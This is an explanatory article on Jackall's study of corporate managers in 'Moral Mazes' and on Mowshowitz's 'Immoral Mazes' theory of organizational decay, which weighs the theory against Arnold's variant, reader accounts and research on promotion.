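# Moral mazes: Jackall's study of corporate managers and Mowshowitz's theory of failing organizations

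## What did Robert Jackall find when he studied corporate managers?

In *Moral Mazes* (1988), the sociologist Robert Jackall described how managers in large American corporations work out what counts as right conduct on the job. The book is an ethnography based on interviews and observation inside a few organizations. He found that managers rose by pleasing particular superiors, that how others interpreted a manager's results mattered more than the results themselves, and that colleagues saw moral objections as a practical nuisance. Three decades later, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz drew on the book for a series of essays called "Immoral Mazes", which set out a general theory of failing organizations that went beyond Jackall's own claims. Others have since applied that theory to AI companies and AI safety groups.

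Jackall set out to study how bureaucracy shapes moral consciousness. By his own account in the introduction, he ended up studying managers' rules for survival and success, and that shift is more or less his finding. He looked for what he called "moral rules-in-use", the rules by which managers actually judged one another, whatever they believed at home or professed in public. Managers suited the question because they both make bureaucratic rules and have to live under them. The book's title refers to both the mazelike structure of big organizations and the moral dilemmas people face inside them. An early version of the argument, "Moral Mazes: Bureaucracy and Managerial Work", appeared in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1983 and won a McKinsey Award.

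Jackall concentrated on what he called upper-middle managers. In the later debate, Mowshowitz uses "middle manager" more broadly, for anyone who both manages others and has a manager, which includes almost everyone in the book below the chief executives. Another term from that debate, "object level", means the work an organization exists to do, such as weaving cloth or making soda ash, as opposed to the reports and politics about that work. Much of what Jackall describes happens to people as they move away from the object level.

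### How he studied them

Jackall did his fieldwork in the 1980s, mainly in three firms, which he gave pseudonyms: Weft Corporation, a large textile company; Alchemy Inc., a chemical company belonging to the conglomerate Covenant Corporation; and Images Inc., a large public relations agency. Jackall (2009) writes in *Moral Mazes Redux* that he also gathered material in 36 other corporations that eventually refused him full access. He added detailed case studies of 18 whistleblowers in 13 large organizations, some of them government bodies.

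This kind of research is good at finding unwritten rules, especially when people explain why a colleague lost standing, but bad at measuring how common a behavior is. Jackall had no comparison group of flat or small firms, so he could not separate the effects of hierarchy from the traits ambitious people bring with them. Some companies also refused him access, and nobody knows whether they were worse than the ones that let him in.

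Some of the dread Jackall recorded at Covenant, one of his main sites, was probably specific to the years he studied it. A new chief executive took over in 1979, reorganized everything and ordered heavy firings, and by 1981 the economy was in recession. Jackall would answer that such upheaval is normal. In the 2009 essay, he wrote that larger organizations have more thorough and more frequent shake-ups, though he offered no figures.

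### How managers rose and fell

Jackall called the structure he found "patrimonial bureaucracy". Each firm was formally a hierarchy of offices with written rules, but personal ties ran throughout it. When managers described their work to an outsider, they almost always named their boss before describing their job. Surfing Complexity's *Prussia meets Versailles* (2022), an engineer's review of the book, compares the mixture to the Prussian state with the court of Louis XIV inside it.

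Each manager owed his boss loyalty and a commitment to a profit figure. The chief executive set the expectations, and subordinates bargained for commitments that were respectable but reachable. A subordinate had to keep his boss from promising too much or being taken by surprise, and he could never contradict the boss in public or go around him. In return he could hope for small privileges, protection when he made mistakes (up to a point that nobody defined), and promotion if the boss moved up. An ambitious manager also needed a patron, often someone several levels higher, who would introduce him to the right people and find him a post in a reorganization.

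All of this depended on who was at the top. When Covenant's new chief executive split the business into five companies, the man he chose to run Alchemy, whom Jackall calls Smith, put former associates into virtually every important position. Managers accepted this as a fact of life and thought that a different choice at the top would have produced a quite different set of winners. After a good first year, Smith promised too much for the next, just as the recession arrived. Alchemy reached about 60 percent of its profit target, and needed some artful bookkeeping to get that far. Smith kept his job, and the blame fell on a few general managers he fired, all from an older division.

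Jackall found that managers left the details to their subordinates. One Alchemy executive explained that a boss who tells a subordinate how to do something has a stake in the method, and so loses the right to reprimand him if it fails. It was safer to state an objective and wait. Vagueness also spared superiors what *Moral mazes* calls "guilty knowledge". A boss would ask for a subordinate's best thinking and keep sending it back as not good enough until the subordinate worked out the solution the boss had in mind from the start. The boss never had to learn what damage that solution would do. Middle managers did know, which gave them reason to pass only good news upward and made them the obvious people to blame later. Credit usually went to the highest-ranking person involved, who shared it as prudence suggested, sometimes with people who had done nothing.

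Results mattered up to a point, which managers at Alchemy placed at about grade 13 on a scale of 25, roughly the top 8.5 percent of management. (A grade is a rank on the company's scale, not a step in the reporting chain.) Above that grade, everyone was assumed to be competent, and promotion depended on style, connections and whether a person made those above him comfortable. Jackall gives three rules of thumb for managers with responsibility for profit. Someone who regularly misses his profit targets will not survive. Someone who always meets them but lacks the social skills will not rise, while someone who sometimes misses them but has the social skills will. Even beating the plan could hurt a manager's credibility, because it made the planning look like guesswork.

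The exceptions were sales managers, who could graph their people's deals, and plant managers, who could count gallons of acid or yards of cloth. They tended to believe that hard work brought success. This suggests that success depended on interpretation where nobody could trace a concrete result to a particular person. Traceable results become scarcer as a manager moves up.

Failure, like success, was a matter of interpretation, and a manager's simplest protection was to change posts every few years, before the consequences arrived. Jackall told Laroche, the editor of the *European Management Journal*, in a 2006 interview that big corporations had no system for tracking credit or blame, "none whatsoever". A company lawyer told Jackall that the people in high positions had never stayed in one place long enough for their problems to catch up with them.

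Managers who moved on quickly could also benefit from what they called "milking" a plant. A manager cuts maintenance and delays replacing equipment, which makes his figures look excellent. His successor has to spend heavily to fix the plant, and so looks like the worse manager.

Jackall found that blame fell on whoever was vulnerable when a problem surfaced. In his clearest example, a contract required Covenant to supply natural gas to a buyer at 20 cents a unit after the market price had risen to $2. The new chief executive wanted this loss off his capital accounts, so Covenant sold the gas operation to another party, who took over the contract. In return, Covenant agreed to buy gas from him at inflated prices, which moved the loss into operating costs. Several steps down, a new vice-president in the chemical company found that a reorganization had given him the plants that bought the expensive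 gas. His division lost money steadily, and he resigned even though the cost had originated elsewhere.

Deciding anything early is dangerous in a world like that. Surfing Complexity retells Jackall's story of an old battery (a bank of ovens for turning coal into coke) that managers kept patching because none of them wanted to be responsible for the decision to replace it. Patching was the sensible choice for each manager, but the battery finally failed outright. Replacement, environmental violations and lawsuits cost more than $100 million in 1979 dollars.

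### The failed process

Jackall describes another loss, which he put at close to $50 million, from a new chemical process that never worked properly in the plant. Nobody wanted to be associated with the failure, and a "circle of blame" formed in which each department defended itself by blaming another. The research and development staff had made one part, the "static" subprocess, work on an experimental scale. They said there was no good reason why the process should not run, so the engineers who had put their ideas into practice must be at fault. The engineers replied that the research had been ill-conceived.

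An upper-middle manager close to the affair had another theory. He believed that a manager whom Jackall calls Noll had milked the plant, skimping on maintenance and making money, and had come out looking like a hero. The plant was then so run down, he thought, that anything the company installed there would have failed. He did not object to milking itself. He said it works well if the manager knows what he is doing and either gets out in time or sells the plant to a buyer who doesn't know about the skipped maintenance. But he said a manager must not put millions of dollars of new equipment into a plant he is milking.

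Interviews cannot show which of these explanations was right about the chemistry, but they do show what an insider regarded as the mistake. He complained about a badly timed investment and does not seem to have considered that wearing out a plant and leaving it to the next manager might be wrong in itself. Another manager, Young, tried to position his business for the future while still meeting the short-run targets. Jackall writes that Young's "fatal error" was to pause in the middle of the race and think about the future, and that his mistakes caught up with him.

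### Brady, and why other managers blamed him

Brady was an accountant by training and an executive in a large company. He found irregular payments, doctored invoices, figures shuffled between accounts and abuse of the pension fund. The chief executive had personally set up a dual reporting system, supposedly to ensure honest accounting. Brady did not realize until late that the chief executive was manipulating the numbers and that the reporting system was partly a spy network, meant to warn the chief executive if anyone got close to his slush fund. When Brady tried to expose what he had found, his bosses got rid of him.

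Jackall then told the story to managers in the companies he was studying and asked what they made of it. They saw no moral question in it, only a practical matter that Brady had handled badly. Their response may be the most telling thing in the book, because they had no stake in the affair and could have sided with Brady without risk to themselves.

They thought his first failing was breaking the basic rules. Under those rules, a manager does not go around his boss. He tells the boss what the boss wants to hear, even when the boss says he wants dissent, and he drops whatever the boss wants dropped. He anticipates the boss's wishes so that the boss never has to give the order. If the boss does not want something reported, the manager's job is to cover it up.

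They also thought he had plenty of excuses for doing nothing. Many other executives must have known and had kept quiet, and the trouble lay in other people's areas. He could have resigned if he found it intolerable, and speaking up was futile anyway because a chief executive was never likely to take the blame. According to *Moral mazes*, they saw the irregularities themselves as a common part of managing in a large corporation, including juggling inventory values, misdating invoices and hiding sums to produce at a better moment.

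The managers most harshly criticized his professional ethics as an accountant. They said a professional code had no bearing on his situation, and that his talk of staying clean was disingenuous because nobody rises that high untainted. Worse, in their view, he had made everyone else uncomfortable by calling their accommodations into question. They too would have got rid of him without qualms. A former vice-president of a large firm told Jackall that doing right at work means doing "what the guy above you wants from you", a line the publisher still uses in its advertising.

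Managers discussing a stranger's case with a sociologist may talk tougher than they would act. But they might just as easily feel pressure to sound decent, and these managers did not try to. Jackall did not think they were unusually bad people. One of them, Tucker, had appointed a black man to supervise white women when he was a plant manager in the Deep South, and had thrown the protesting foremen out of his office. Jackall argues that for men like Tucker, too, silence and covering for colleagues become prudent and even virtuous where private trust is the only real defense.

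### Reception and Jackall's later views

The book was well received. According to Gabriel Henriques's Portuguese review of the anniversary edition, the Association of American Publishers' scholarly division named it the outstanding business and management book of 1988. The publisher's flyer for that edition quotes praise from *Science* and the *Journal of Business Ethics*, though publishers choose favorable quotations for their flyers.

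A 1988 symposium in the *International Journal of Politics, Culture and Society* printed extracts from Jackall's manuscript alongside reviews of the full text. One review, *Protestant Residues in Corporate Ethics*, identifies seven Protestant motifs in his description of the corporation and argues that bureaucracy eventually turns religious norms into something else. It calls bureaucracy a "decivilizing process" that makes people less spontaneous and expressive. Any disagreement with Jackall is about the religious origins of corporate ethics, and he had himself written of "a Calvinist world without a Calvinist God", where the old anxiety about salvation survives without its comforts. The review extends his interpretation but does not change the evidence for it.

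In the 2006 interview, Laroche asked whether two decades of flattening and decentralization had changed the corporation. Jackall replied that he had done no extensive fieldwork in decentralized organizations, and that whether personal ties mattered as much there was an empirical question. From conversations, he suspected they might matter even more. He also said there was little data on women managers in industrial corporations, though he had seen no difference in behavior in publishing and public relations. He was surer about Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its people faced pressure for quick returns and no accountability for later consequences, so taking the money and running became, in his words, "an occupational virtue". Enron also had an elaborate code of ethics, but Jackall saw no necessary connection between such codes and how managers behave day to day.

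Jackall goes much further in his essay for the 2010 anniversary edition. The shorter version, published in 2009, extends his argument to the financial crisis and describes big organizations as "vast systems of organized irresponsibility". He finds the same habits among investment bankers, regulators, university presidents and big-city mayors. None of this rests on fieldwork like that of the 1980s, and the passages on immigration and on lending to minority borrowers are political argument. The essay shows what Jackall thought his findings meant, but adds little support for them.

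Jackall had always believed his findings reached beyond business, and in the book he says that managers' experiences resonate with those of people in academia, medicine, science and politics. But he never estimated how many firms or managers fit his description. He also acknowledged that some organizations tolerate and even encourage dissent within working groups, and that standards a leader imposes occasionally take root, though they typically last only as long as the leader does.

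The closest Jackall came to proposing a law tying the harm to the number of levels in a hierarchy was to observe that managers' view of their work, and of the people it affects, grows more abstract as they climb. He offered no programme of reform, and he was scathing about consultants who end their books with a vision of the future that makes their own services indispensable. His closing question, in the passage that Justin Duke excerpts, is how an individual manager can act in such a world and keep a sense of personal integrity, but he does not answer it.

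## How did Zvi Mowshowitz turn the study into a general theory?

Mowshowitz answers the question Jackall left open by saying that the manager should quit, ideally today. He spends most of his series trying to explain why he thinks so many organizations become worth quitting.

Sarah Constantin recommended Jackall's book in January 2019 on LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and AI. Mowshowitz credits his friends Constantin, Ben Hoffman and Michael Vassar with getting him to read it and take it seriously. He posted long extracts from it that May. Between 28 December 2019 and 6 February 2020 he published *Immoral Mazes*, a series of seventeen posts that runs to about 40,000 words before the closing roundup. The posts start with competition in general, then cover the life of a manager, advice for individuals, a list of 37 numbered claims about how mazes arise, and finally causes and remedies.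 He wrote a short summary in May 2020 and returned to the subject in a 2023 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Simulacra levels, moral mazes, and low-hanging fruit*.

Mowshowitz deliberately changed "moral maze" to "immoral maze". The original term suggested to him a place where people struggle to tell what is right, and he thought Jackall's evidence showed something worse, that managers had come to treat immorality as a virtue. This is a stronger claim than Jackall's. The managers who condemned Brady thought he was imprudent and disloyal, which does not mean they admired fraud for its own sake.

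### Why competition usually leaves room for other things

The series starts with Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* rather than with Jackall. Alexander used Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, as a name for competition that forces everyone to give up whatever they value apart from winning. If one farmer works through every holiday and undercuts his neighbors, they have to do the same or go out of business, and they all end up with no holidays and no more money than before.

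Taken literally, this argument predicts a far worse world than the one people live in. Mowshowitz replies that it holds only under perfect competition, where every seller offers the same thing, buyers know everything, and anyone can enter or leave the market. Sellers in such a market just break even, so a seller who spends anything on another purpose makes a loss. Real markets are rarely like this. Shops differ in location and quality, customers don't check every price, and people have different skills and tastes. These conditions allow for what he calls slack, which is time, money or freedom that people don't have to spend on competing.

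Mowshowitz then describes what he calls super-perfect competition, which is worse for competitors than the textbook kind. Under perfect competition, sellers who would lose money leave, and the rest break even. If leaving is expensive, too many of them stay, prices fall further, and competitors as a group lose by taking part. He thinks ambitious middle managers face this kind of competition.

### Why managers lose that protection

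In this market the managers are the goods on sale and their bosses are the buyers. Jackall found that above a certain grade everyone assumed everyone else was competent, and Mowshowitz's argument relies on managers holding that belief. He thinks the belief itself is "completely bonkers", because large differences in ability remain at every level. But a manager gains nothing from a talent his boss does not believe in, and colleagues who notice it may treat him as a threat.

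Other differences between candidates stop helping too. A manager who cares where he lives loses to one who will move anywhere. A manager who protects his subordinates when it hurts him looks weak. Few records survive to show who did good work years ago. The candidates still differ in how well they play politics and how much they will visibly give up. Jackall's higher-level managers commonly spent twelve to fourteen hours a day at the office, and they had to choose their friends carefully, because friends would ask them to use their influence. Managers lose a lot by leaving, since the connections and local knowledge they spent years acquiring are of little use elsewhere.

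Mowshowitz makes an exception for managers who visibly give up on promotion. They can usually stay where they are, because somebody has to keep the work going and they no longer threaten anyone. Jackall described such managers, who had decided that the hours or the stress were not worth it. The competition is therefore all-consuming only for those who still want to rise, so super-perfect competition is a looser fit than the name implies. Mowshowitz later admitted that his opening posts on competition had confused many readers and that he would look for a different approach if he started again, though he stood by their claims.

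### How mazes grow, spread and fail

Mowshowitz next argues that people who put their own advancement first will, by default, advance further than people who do not. He adds that pursuing advancement changes them. Colleagues are good at noticing someone who only pretends to share their priorities, so the surest way to look committed is to become committed. Managers come to see the behavior that gets them promoted as natural and even admirable.

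Once in charge, they look for allies who are likely to have power later, which means people like themselves. They reward those people and anyone else who rewards them, without needing an explicit agreement. A colleague who cares about the product, or about getting home to his family, looks like a poor ally. Because a middle manager's performance is already hard to judge, people who benefit from the confusion can easily add to it. Mowshowitz calls the degree to which an organization works this way its maze level, but he offers no way to measure it.

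Jackall's cases are consistent with this account, but they also fit other explanations. The theory predicts Smith's appointments at Alchemy, but any boss who prefers people he knows would make similar ones. If managers there were right that the winners depended on who was at the top, then patronage and luck explain much of the selection that Mowshowitz attributes to single-minded ambition.

Mowshowitz extends the process beyond the firm. People with these habits prefer to deal with others who share them, whether as customers, investors, officials or journalists. He sees the same thing in venture capital, where founders put on a show of doing business for their investors, who must themselves please the investors in the next round. When mazes are rare, they are at a disadvantage, because they waste effort and outsiders won't go along with their habits. Once mazes are common enough, they have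 the advantage, and new companies start out more mazelike because their backers expect it.

Mazes are held in check because they do their real work badly, so they eventually collapse or lose out to smaller, newer organizations. Mowshowitz thinks this replacement is the main way maze levels fall. A bold leader can occasionally turn an old organization around, but usually has to remove so many people that only the name survives. He also uses replacement to explain the puzzle about Moloch. Each organization tends to get worse with age, but the world improves because new ones keep taking over.

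Mowshowitz worries that rich societies have stopped letting big organizations die. He extends the argument to the decline of nations and civilizations, which he says is happening "here and now". He offers little evidence for this, appealing mostly to readers' own impressions of public life, and he concedes that he has "in no way proven" that maze levels are higher than they used to be.

### From three levels of hierarchy to six

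Mowshowitz's theory also considers how many levels an organization has, which is the easiest part to check on an organization chart. He sees little danger with two levels, a boss and the people who report to him, because the boss personally bears the good and bad results of his decisions.

A third level creates middle managers, but every conversation between a superior and a subordinate still includes the head of the organization or someone who does the object-level work, both of whom have reason to keep it grounded. At four levels, some middle managers report to other middle managers, though each still deals directly with the top or the bottom. At five, some managers deal with neither, and at six, those managers deal with each other.

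Mowshowitz gives no head counts, so the following figures are illustrative and assume that every manager has exactly seven direct reports. "Insulated" managers are those who deal directly with neither the head nor any line worker.

| Levels | People | Managers | Insulated managers | Share of managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57 | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 400 | 57 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 2,801 | 400 | 49 | 12% |
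| 6 | 19,608 | 2,801 | 392 | 14% |

The insulated share hardly changes between five levels and six. With seven reports each, it can never exceed one in seven, however deep the hierarchy gets, because most managers directly supervise line workers. Extra levels do lengthen the chain between the factory floor and the chief executive. At six levels, the 392 insulated managers form two successive layers, with 343 people reporting to 49. News from the floor therefore has to pass through a conversation in which neither person has direct contact with the floor or the chief executive. Each further level adds another such conversation. If depth does the damage Mowshowitz describes, it does so by lengthening this chain rather than by increasing the share of insulated managers.

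Mowshowitz is wary of any organization with four levels of hierarchy. His suspicion grows with each additional level, until he assumes the organization is a maze unless shown otherwise. He also guesses that efforts to defend a good culture will eventually fail in organizations larger than roughly Dunbar's number, the 150 or so people one person can maintain relationships with. If each manager has seven reports, an organization passes that size while filling its fourth level.

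Mowshowitz's direct evidence comes from his own career. Several of his employers added levels of hierarchy while he was there, and each time, he writes, the company became more mazelike and less productive, including once when he was running it. These are only a handful of cases, and he judged them himself. Companies that add levels are also usually growing and changing in other ways. He also mentions that one of Jackall's corporations had more than twenty ranks, but those were grades, not levels of hierarchy.

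### Seven signs of a maze

Mowshowitz offers seven signs of a maze for people deciding where to work or whom to do business with. He expects the first two to provide most of the useful information.

1. The organization has many levels of hierarchy.
2. People lack skin in the game. A large company has only so much ownership to hand out, and managers who change posts quickly escape the results of their decisions anyway.
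3. People lack soul in the game, which means caring about the result for its own sake, apart from money or blame.
4. Asked what they do, people say whom they work for, as Jackall's managers did.
5. Nobody believes that one manager can be much better than another at the actual work, so excellence earns no reward.
6. Nobody has any slack.
7. The way people talk and behave gives the place away. This last sign is really an instruction to pay attention and to believe what people reveal about themselves.

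An outsider can count only the first, and even then it may be unclear whether to include investors or a parent company. The others call for judgment, and several are part of what Mowshowitz means by a maze, so someone who labels a company a maze because its managers have no slack can't then cite that company as evidence that mazes destroy slack. Mowshowitz originally wrote that a person whose bosses have soul in the game is safe, but later conceded this was probably too strong.

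### Causes and remedies

He lists ten causes for the rise he believes has taken place. One, which he considers largely unavoidable, is that modern life needs bigger organizations than earlier societies did. He guesses, with low confidence, that this explains a substantial part of the rise but less than half.

Much of the rest is some form of protection. Regulation imposes fixed costs that large companies can absorb but small ones often can't. Governments rescue failing large companies or merge them into bigger ones, as in the 2008 financial crisis. Rent seeking, or capturing wealth instead of creating it, has become respectable. People also want to feel safe from blame, and a buyer who picks the well-known supplier has an excuse if something goes wrong.

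Some of his other causes are about what people learn to accept. He argues that school accustoms children to arbitrary demands, that workers who move cities for a job lose the friends who might have told them it was a bad bargain, and that many job seekers don't know what life in middle management is like. He also names machine learning, because it helps managers who already manage by a metric without understanding what lies behind it, and because it gives an advantage to whoever has the most data. The tenth cause is that mazes encourage more mazes.

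Large companies pay more than small ones, which the economist Tyler Cowen takes as a sign that their workers produce more. Mowshowitz thinks the companies are paying people to put up with unpleasant work, or paying what a high-status job seems to deserve. The pay gap alone doesn't show who is right, so this part of Mowshowitz's theory depends heavily on interpretation.

Mowshowitz advises individuals to avoid mazes and to leave if they are already in one, even for less money. He says someone who truly can't leave should stop chasing promotion and do enough to keep the job, or take bold risks and care less about the outcome. He advises founders to keep their organizations small and flat, hire slowly, and fire anyone who deceives colleagues or games a metric.

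Mowshowitz doesn't expect his remedy to work forever. He applies Goodhart's law to it, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people are rewarded according to it. If a founder punishes deception, people learn to pretend that they don't deceive. In a large organization, he writes, every known strategy is only "a holding action".

For society as a whole, he suggests lighter regulation, an end to corporate subsidies and bailouts, and changes to the law on lawsuits. He would also reform American health insurance, which keeps people in large firms because coverage is expensive for the self-employed. Customers could buy from small local businesses and give more respect to people who do useful work. He is skeptical of breaking up big companies because he regards the government, which would have to do it, as the biggest maze of all. He says the political changes would lower maze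 levels but declines to say whether they are good policy overall.

The tenth remedy is the only one that a single rich person could attempt. In *Create a Full Alternative Stack* (2020), Mowshowitz proposes that someone with several hundred million dollars or more offer talented people and companies a contract. Those who accepted would cut all ties with mazes, take no outside funding and do nothing merely to look successful. In return, the funder would pay for their work and, once they had proved themselves, guarantee their families' financial security, much like academic tenure. His model for individuals is the MacArthur grant, then $625,000, though he thinks lifelong independence would take about ten times as much. Companies would agree on milestones and funding in advance, as biotechnology firms do, and promise never to go public or sell themselves to a maze. In the full version, participants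 would have their own territory and supply all their own goods and services.

Mowshowitz recognizes that the main difficulty is that people will game the funder's decisions, whether he publishes criteria or relies on his own judgment. The safest defense is to stay small enough to know everyone well, but a small group still has to buy most of what it needs from the world it is trying to escape. He suggests that several groups might each build a part, and admits that this would be very hard.

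### Moloch's Army

Mowshowitz says that the series explains mazes through self-interest, which is "far from the whole picture". He believes that some people also have a mindset of opposing everything of value, instinctively and without hope of gain. He says that these people promote others who share the mindset, that they are more common among the powerful than one would think, and that mazes depend on them. He calls them Moloch's Army, and says he has not found a way to explain the idea "without sounding crazy".

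Mowshowitz uses the idea of Moloch's Army to fill a real gap in his theory. His account of competition describes the bind managers are in, but not how so many of them came to believe that ability and results don't matter. Still, he mostly names the missing explanation rather than supplying it. He gives no way to recognize a member of the Army, and none of Jackall's cases requires one. Even the chief executive who deceived Brady had an ordinary motive, since he was protecting a slush fund. Ambition, fear and habit explain the cases fairly well.

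### Raymond Arnold's narrower version

Raymond Arnold, who had helped edit the series, thought it assumed more than its practical advice required. His *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* (2023) keeps the argument about levels and adds a mechanism. He starts with a company that has a chief executive and one worker who makes widgets. Both are in touch with reality, because the executive sees whether the company makes money and the worker sees whether the widgets work. A middle manager gets weaker feedback than either but still talks to both. Two middle managers also talk to each other, and a management culture begins.

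With a second layer of middle managers, the upper layer knows mostly what the lower one reports. It has to base promotions on rough signs of progress, so the lower managers learn to produce those signs. With a third layer, which makes five levels in all, the managers in the center never talk to anyone who deals with a real-world problem. By then management has its own career ladder. Those who climb it fastest decide who climbs next, and they tend to choose people like themselves.

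The process is "recursive" because each generation of staff builds on the habits of the one before. At first people do things that look valuable. Their successors pretend to do such things. Later still, the pretense becomes a token that managers trade for favors, and nobody thinks of it as pretending. Arnold says that real companies don't pass through neat stages, and that readers can accept or reject each stage separately.

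His evidence is a set of anecdotes, most of them anonymous. In the most candid one, he was building a tool at Spotify to give new employees the right software and permissions when he found that someone in another office was building an overlapping tool. He was surprised by how territorial he felt and how easily he found reasons to keep his own project. As he remembers it, both men carried on for about another year, and neither tool was ever quite finished. The story shows how a well-meaning person can start defending a project for the wrong reasons, but it is weak evidence about the effect of management levels, because two rivals in a company with few levels might have done the same.

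Arnold sets aside three of Mowshowitz's ideas that he finds at least somewhat plausible but harder to argue for: that super-perfect competition eliminates slack, that mazes are especially destructive to human value, and that senior managers use ambiguity about people's motives to test their loyalty. His mechanism requires only that managers are hard to evaluate, that people like to advance, and that those who advance choose their successors. It doesn't depend on Moloch's Army or on any view about the decline of civilizations. Even so, he calls his arguments "pretty abstract and handwavy", though good enough to make the idea a serious hypothesis.

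## How well do the theory's claims hold up?

Arnold invited skeptics to say what evidence would change their minds, and he thought the question deserved serious research. Most of the evidence so far comes from readers who compared the theory with their own jobs, and they disagree about what they saw.

### How common mazes are, and how bad

A former middle manager at Google recognized the pattern. Coaching subordinates intensively made the team more productive but did nothing for the manager's career, because nobody higher up could tell what had caused the improvement. The subordinates knew, but they were too junior for their opinions to count. Promotion depended on "managing up and across", which meant doing things that influential people would notice. Company policy also restricted middle managers more than the people above or below them, which made the work much less enjoyable and so favored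 people who mainly wanted promotion.

A software engineer who rose through the ranks at Google disagreed. The engineer believed that what earned colleagues good ratings and promotions was actually valuable, and partly credited regular planning and performance reviews that tried to keep to objective standards. Both accounts may be accurate, because other people can inspect an engineer's work more easily than the effect of a manager's coaching. Jackall found the same divide between managers with countable results and everyone else.

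Another skeptic had worked for roughly ten years at a firm that grew from 3,000 to 10,000 staff, and estimated that each manager had around seven reports. That implies between four and five levels, enough to make Mowshowitz wary. But this manager found that most colleagues behaved reasonably and thought politics was too much work. The usual failing, a milder one, was that a manager would avoid doing something good for the business because it would hurt them personally.

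Two family stories are harder to reconcile with the theory. One reader's father, a middle manager in a Fortune 500 company with roughly eight levels of management, worked fewer hours than the reader, who managed nobody. An earlier employer had promoted him even though he had refused to relocate because his family objected. Another reader's wife was a senior manager at a nonprofit with fewer than a thousand core staff, where her bosses expected her to answer calls and emails at all hours. A vice-president there seems to have made up an entire program, which brought in a thousandth of the projected revenue. The organization ended up about 25 percent short, and the vice-president kept the job. These are only two secondhand stories, but the much bigger company sounds healthier.

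Mowshowitz noticed that many readers said their employers weren't mazes despite being big enough, or were less mazelike than he would expect. He gave several reasons for discounting these reports. His readers care about clear thinking and probably chose their jobs accordingly, and someone sacrificing everything for promotion wouldn't have time to read a book-length series. People are also more likely to comment when they disagree. These are fair points about sampling, but a series on how awful big organizations are must also attract people who already dislike theirs.

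Mowshowitz's other reasons are harder to accept. He says that people avoid noticing when they are in a maze, and that some have changed themselves so much that they can no longer tell. If so, a manager's report of a maze supports the theory, but a denial doesn't count against it, because the manager may be unable to see the maze. Only testimony from people who have left could still count against the theory. Mowshowitz says his own estimates of several employers' maze levels jumped in the months after he quit, so former managers who look back and still see little wrong should be taken seriously.

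One reader raised a more basic objection, asking why big corporations' laptops and medicines keep getting better if the corporations are so dysfunctional. Mowshowitz's closing post suggests that the few people who do real work must be extraordinarily productive. That could be true, but it creates a similar problem, because good products no longer count against the theory. To test the suggestion, he would need an independent way of finding out who did the work.

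### Whom firms promote

Researchers have better data on promotion. The Peter Principle, named after a 1969 book, holds that people rise until they reach a job they do badly. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) tested the idea on sales workers at 131 firms. According to Fin24's *Why the wrong people often get promoted* (2019), the data covered 38,843 workers, and the firms promoted 1,553 of them, about 4 percent, to manager. Benson and colleagues found that firms prioritized a worker's current sales over characteristics that better predicted success as a manager.

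An earlier version of the study, Benson, Li and Shue (2018), used a different sample of 214 firms. Outstanding sales made promotion more likely but were also associated with lower later sales among the people the new manager supervised. The firms were not necessarily foolish, since, as NBER's *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* points out, they may have accepted some bad managers to keep everyone else motivated. In support of this reading, the magazine CFO reports that firms gave sales less weight in promotions when the managerial job carried more responsibility and when they already paid salespeople well for performance.

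This research mostly counts against extending Mowshowitz's claim about selection to the lower ranks. These firms did reward measurable results, if anything too much. But the study covers people leaving jobs where everyone has a sales figure, and Jackall had already found that results mattered up to a certain grade. It provides little evidence about the upper-middle managers who worried him.

A firm can also end up with bad managers without any of them being ruthless, if it promotes good workers into jobs that need other skills. *The Peter Principle Revisited* (2009) explored this in a computer simulation of a pyramid-shaped organization. If people kept their competence when they moved up, promoting the best performers worked well. If competence in the new job was unrelated to competence in the old one, the same policy quickly made the organization less efficient. When it was unclear which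 assumption was right, the safest policies were to promote people at random or to alternate between the best and the worst. The simulated workers had no loyalties or ambitions, so politics played no part in the decline. Whether real firms resemble the simulation depends on how far skills carry over between jobs, which the study did not measure.

### Counting levels of hierarchy

Mowshowitz wrote that one of Jackall's corporations had more than twenty ranks, and at one point called these levels of management. In the long argument that followed, readers objected that no such company could exist. Even if every manager had only two direct reports, a hierarchy of 20 levels would need just over a million people (2<sup>20</sup> − 1), and one of 25 levels would need about 33.6 million. Mowshowitz agreed that he had written too quickly and corrected the text, but kept his main point that a company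 with five or more levels has a much bigger problem than one with up to three.

Grades are a poor guide to management levels because they can overstate or understate the number of levels. At Weft, a manager at grade 20 out of 29 was in the top 12 percent of management. That group begins three steps above the lowest managers if each manager supervises two others, and about one step above them if each supervises seven. At a giant retail and technology company, an employee counted only eight salary levels between a new programmer and the chief executive, but reporting chains of seven to ten people.

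Correcting the figure removes what looked like the theory's most dramatic example, but doesn't refute the theory. Depth is also still hard to separate from size, since big organizations usually have more layers of management. A reader of John Wentworth's *Why Large Bureaucratic Organizations?* (2024), an essay with a rival theory, put the discount grocer Aldi at five layers and Walmart at nine, without giving a source for either count. Walmart has about eight times as many employees, but with seven reports per manager that would account for only about one extra layer. If the counts are right, similar businesses can differ in depth for reasons other than size, and researchers could check whether their managers behave differently.

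The military is a good test of the theory because it is designed to have many levels of hierarchy. One reader who had seen the US Army from the inside recognized several of the behaviors Jackall describes. Another, who knew long-serving personnel, had heard of milder versions. A third told of a friend at an Army laboratory whose superiors ordered him to use nanotechnology in infrared sensors, although infrared wavelengths are far too long for nanotechnology to make sense there. One of his failed experiments accidentally grew tiny, useless structures, and it was eventually published as an attempt to use nanotechnology.

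Readers offered reasons why the military might do better than its depth suggests. Its goals are often specific, some of its members bear the consequences personally, and many believe in what they are doing. Frequent transfers might both help and hurt, since officers have less time to build personal alliances but can move on before their mistakes are discovered. If these things can keep a deep hierarchy from becoming a maze, then depth is only a risk factor, and Mowshowitz is too quick to assume that any deep organization is a maze.

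The best defense of middle management came from someone who had been a middle manager for more than ten years, in organizations of over 1,000 people. This manager had seen events like those in Arnold's anecdotes and agreed that they were worth preventing. But suppose the production team wants a product to be blue because that's easier, marketing wants it red because red sells, and logistics wants it smaller so that it stacks. No team can settle this alone, and the chief executive shouldn't spend time on it, so middle managers have to work out a compromise. Two of the three teams will probably decide that the managers have no clue. A chief executive who does this work directly may also rely on knowledge of the shop floor that is years out of date.

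This makes workers' complaints that their managers are out of touch weaker evidence of a maze, because the workers may have lost an argument that somebody had to lose. Arnold's worry about managers who deal only with other managers remains, because a firm can need such people and still be harmed by having them.

His worry is partly about information, because even modest losses could add up. If, for illustration, 80 percent of bad news were passed on in each conversation, 64 percent would remain after two conversations and 41 percent after four.

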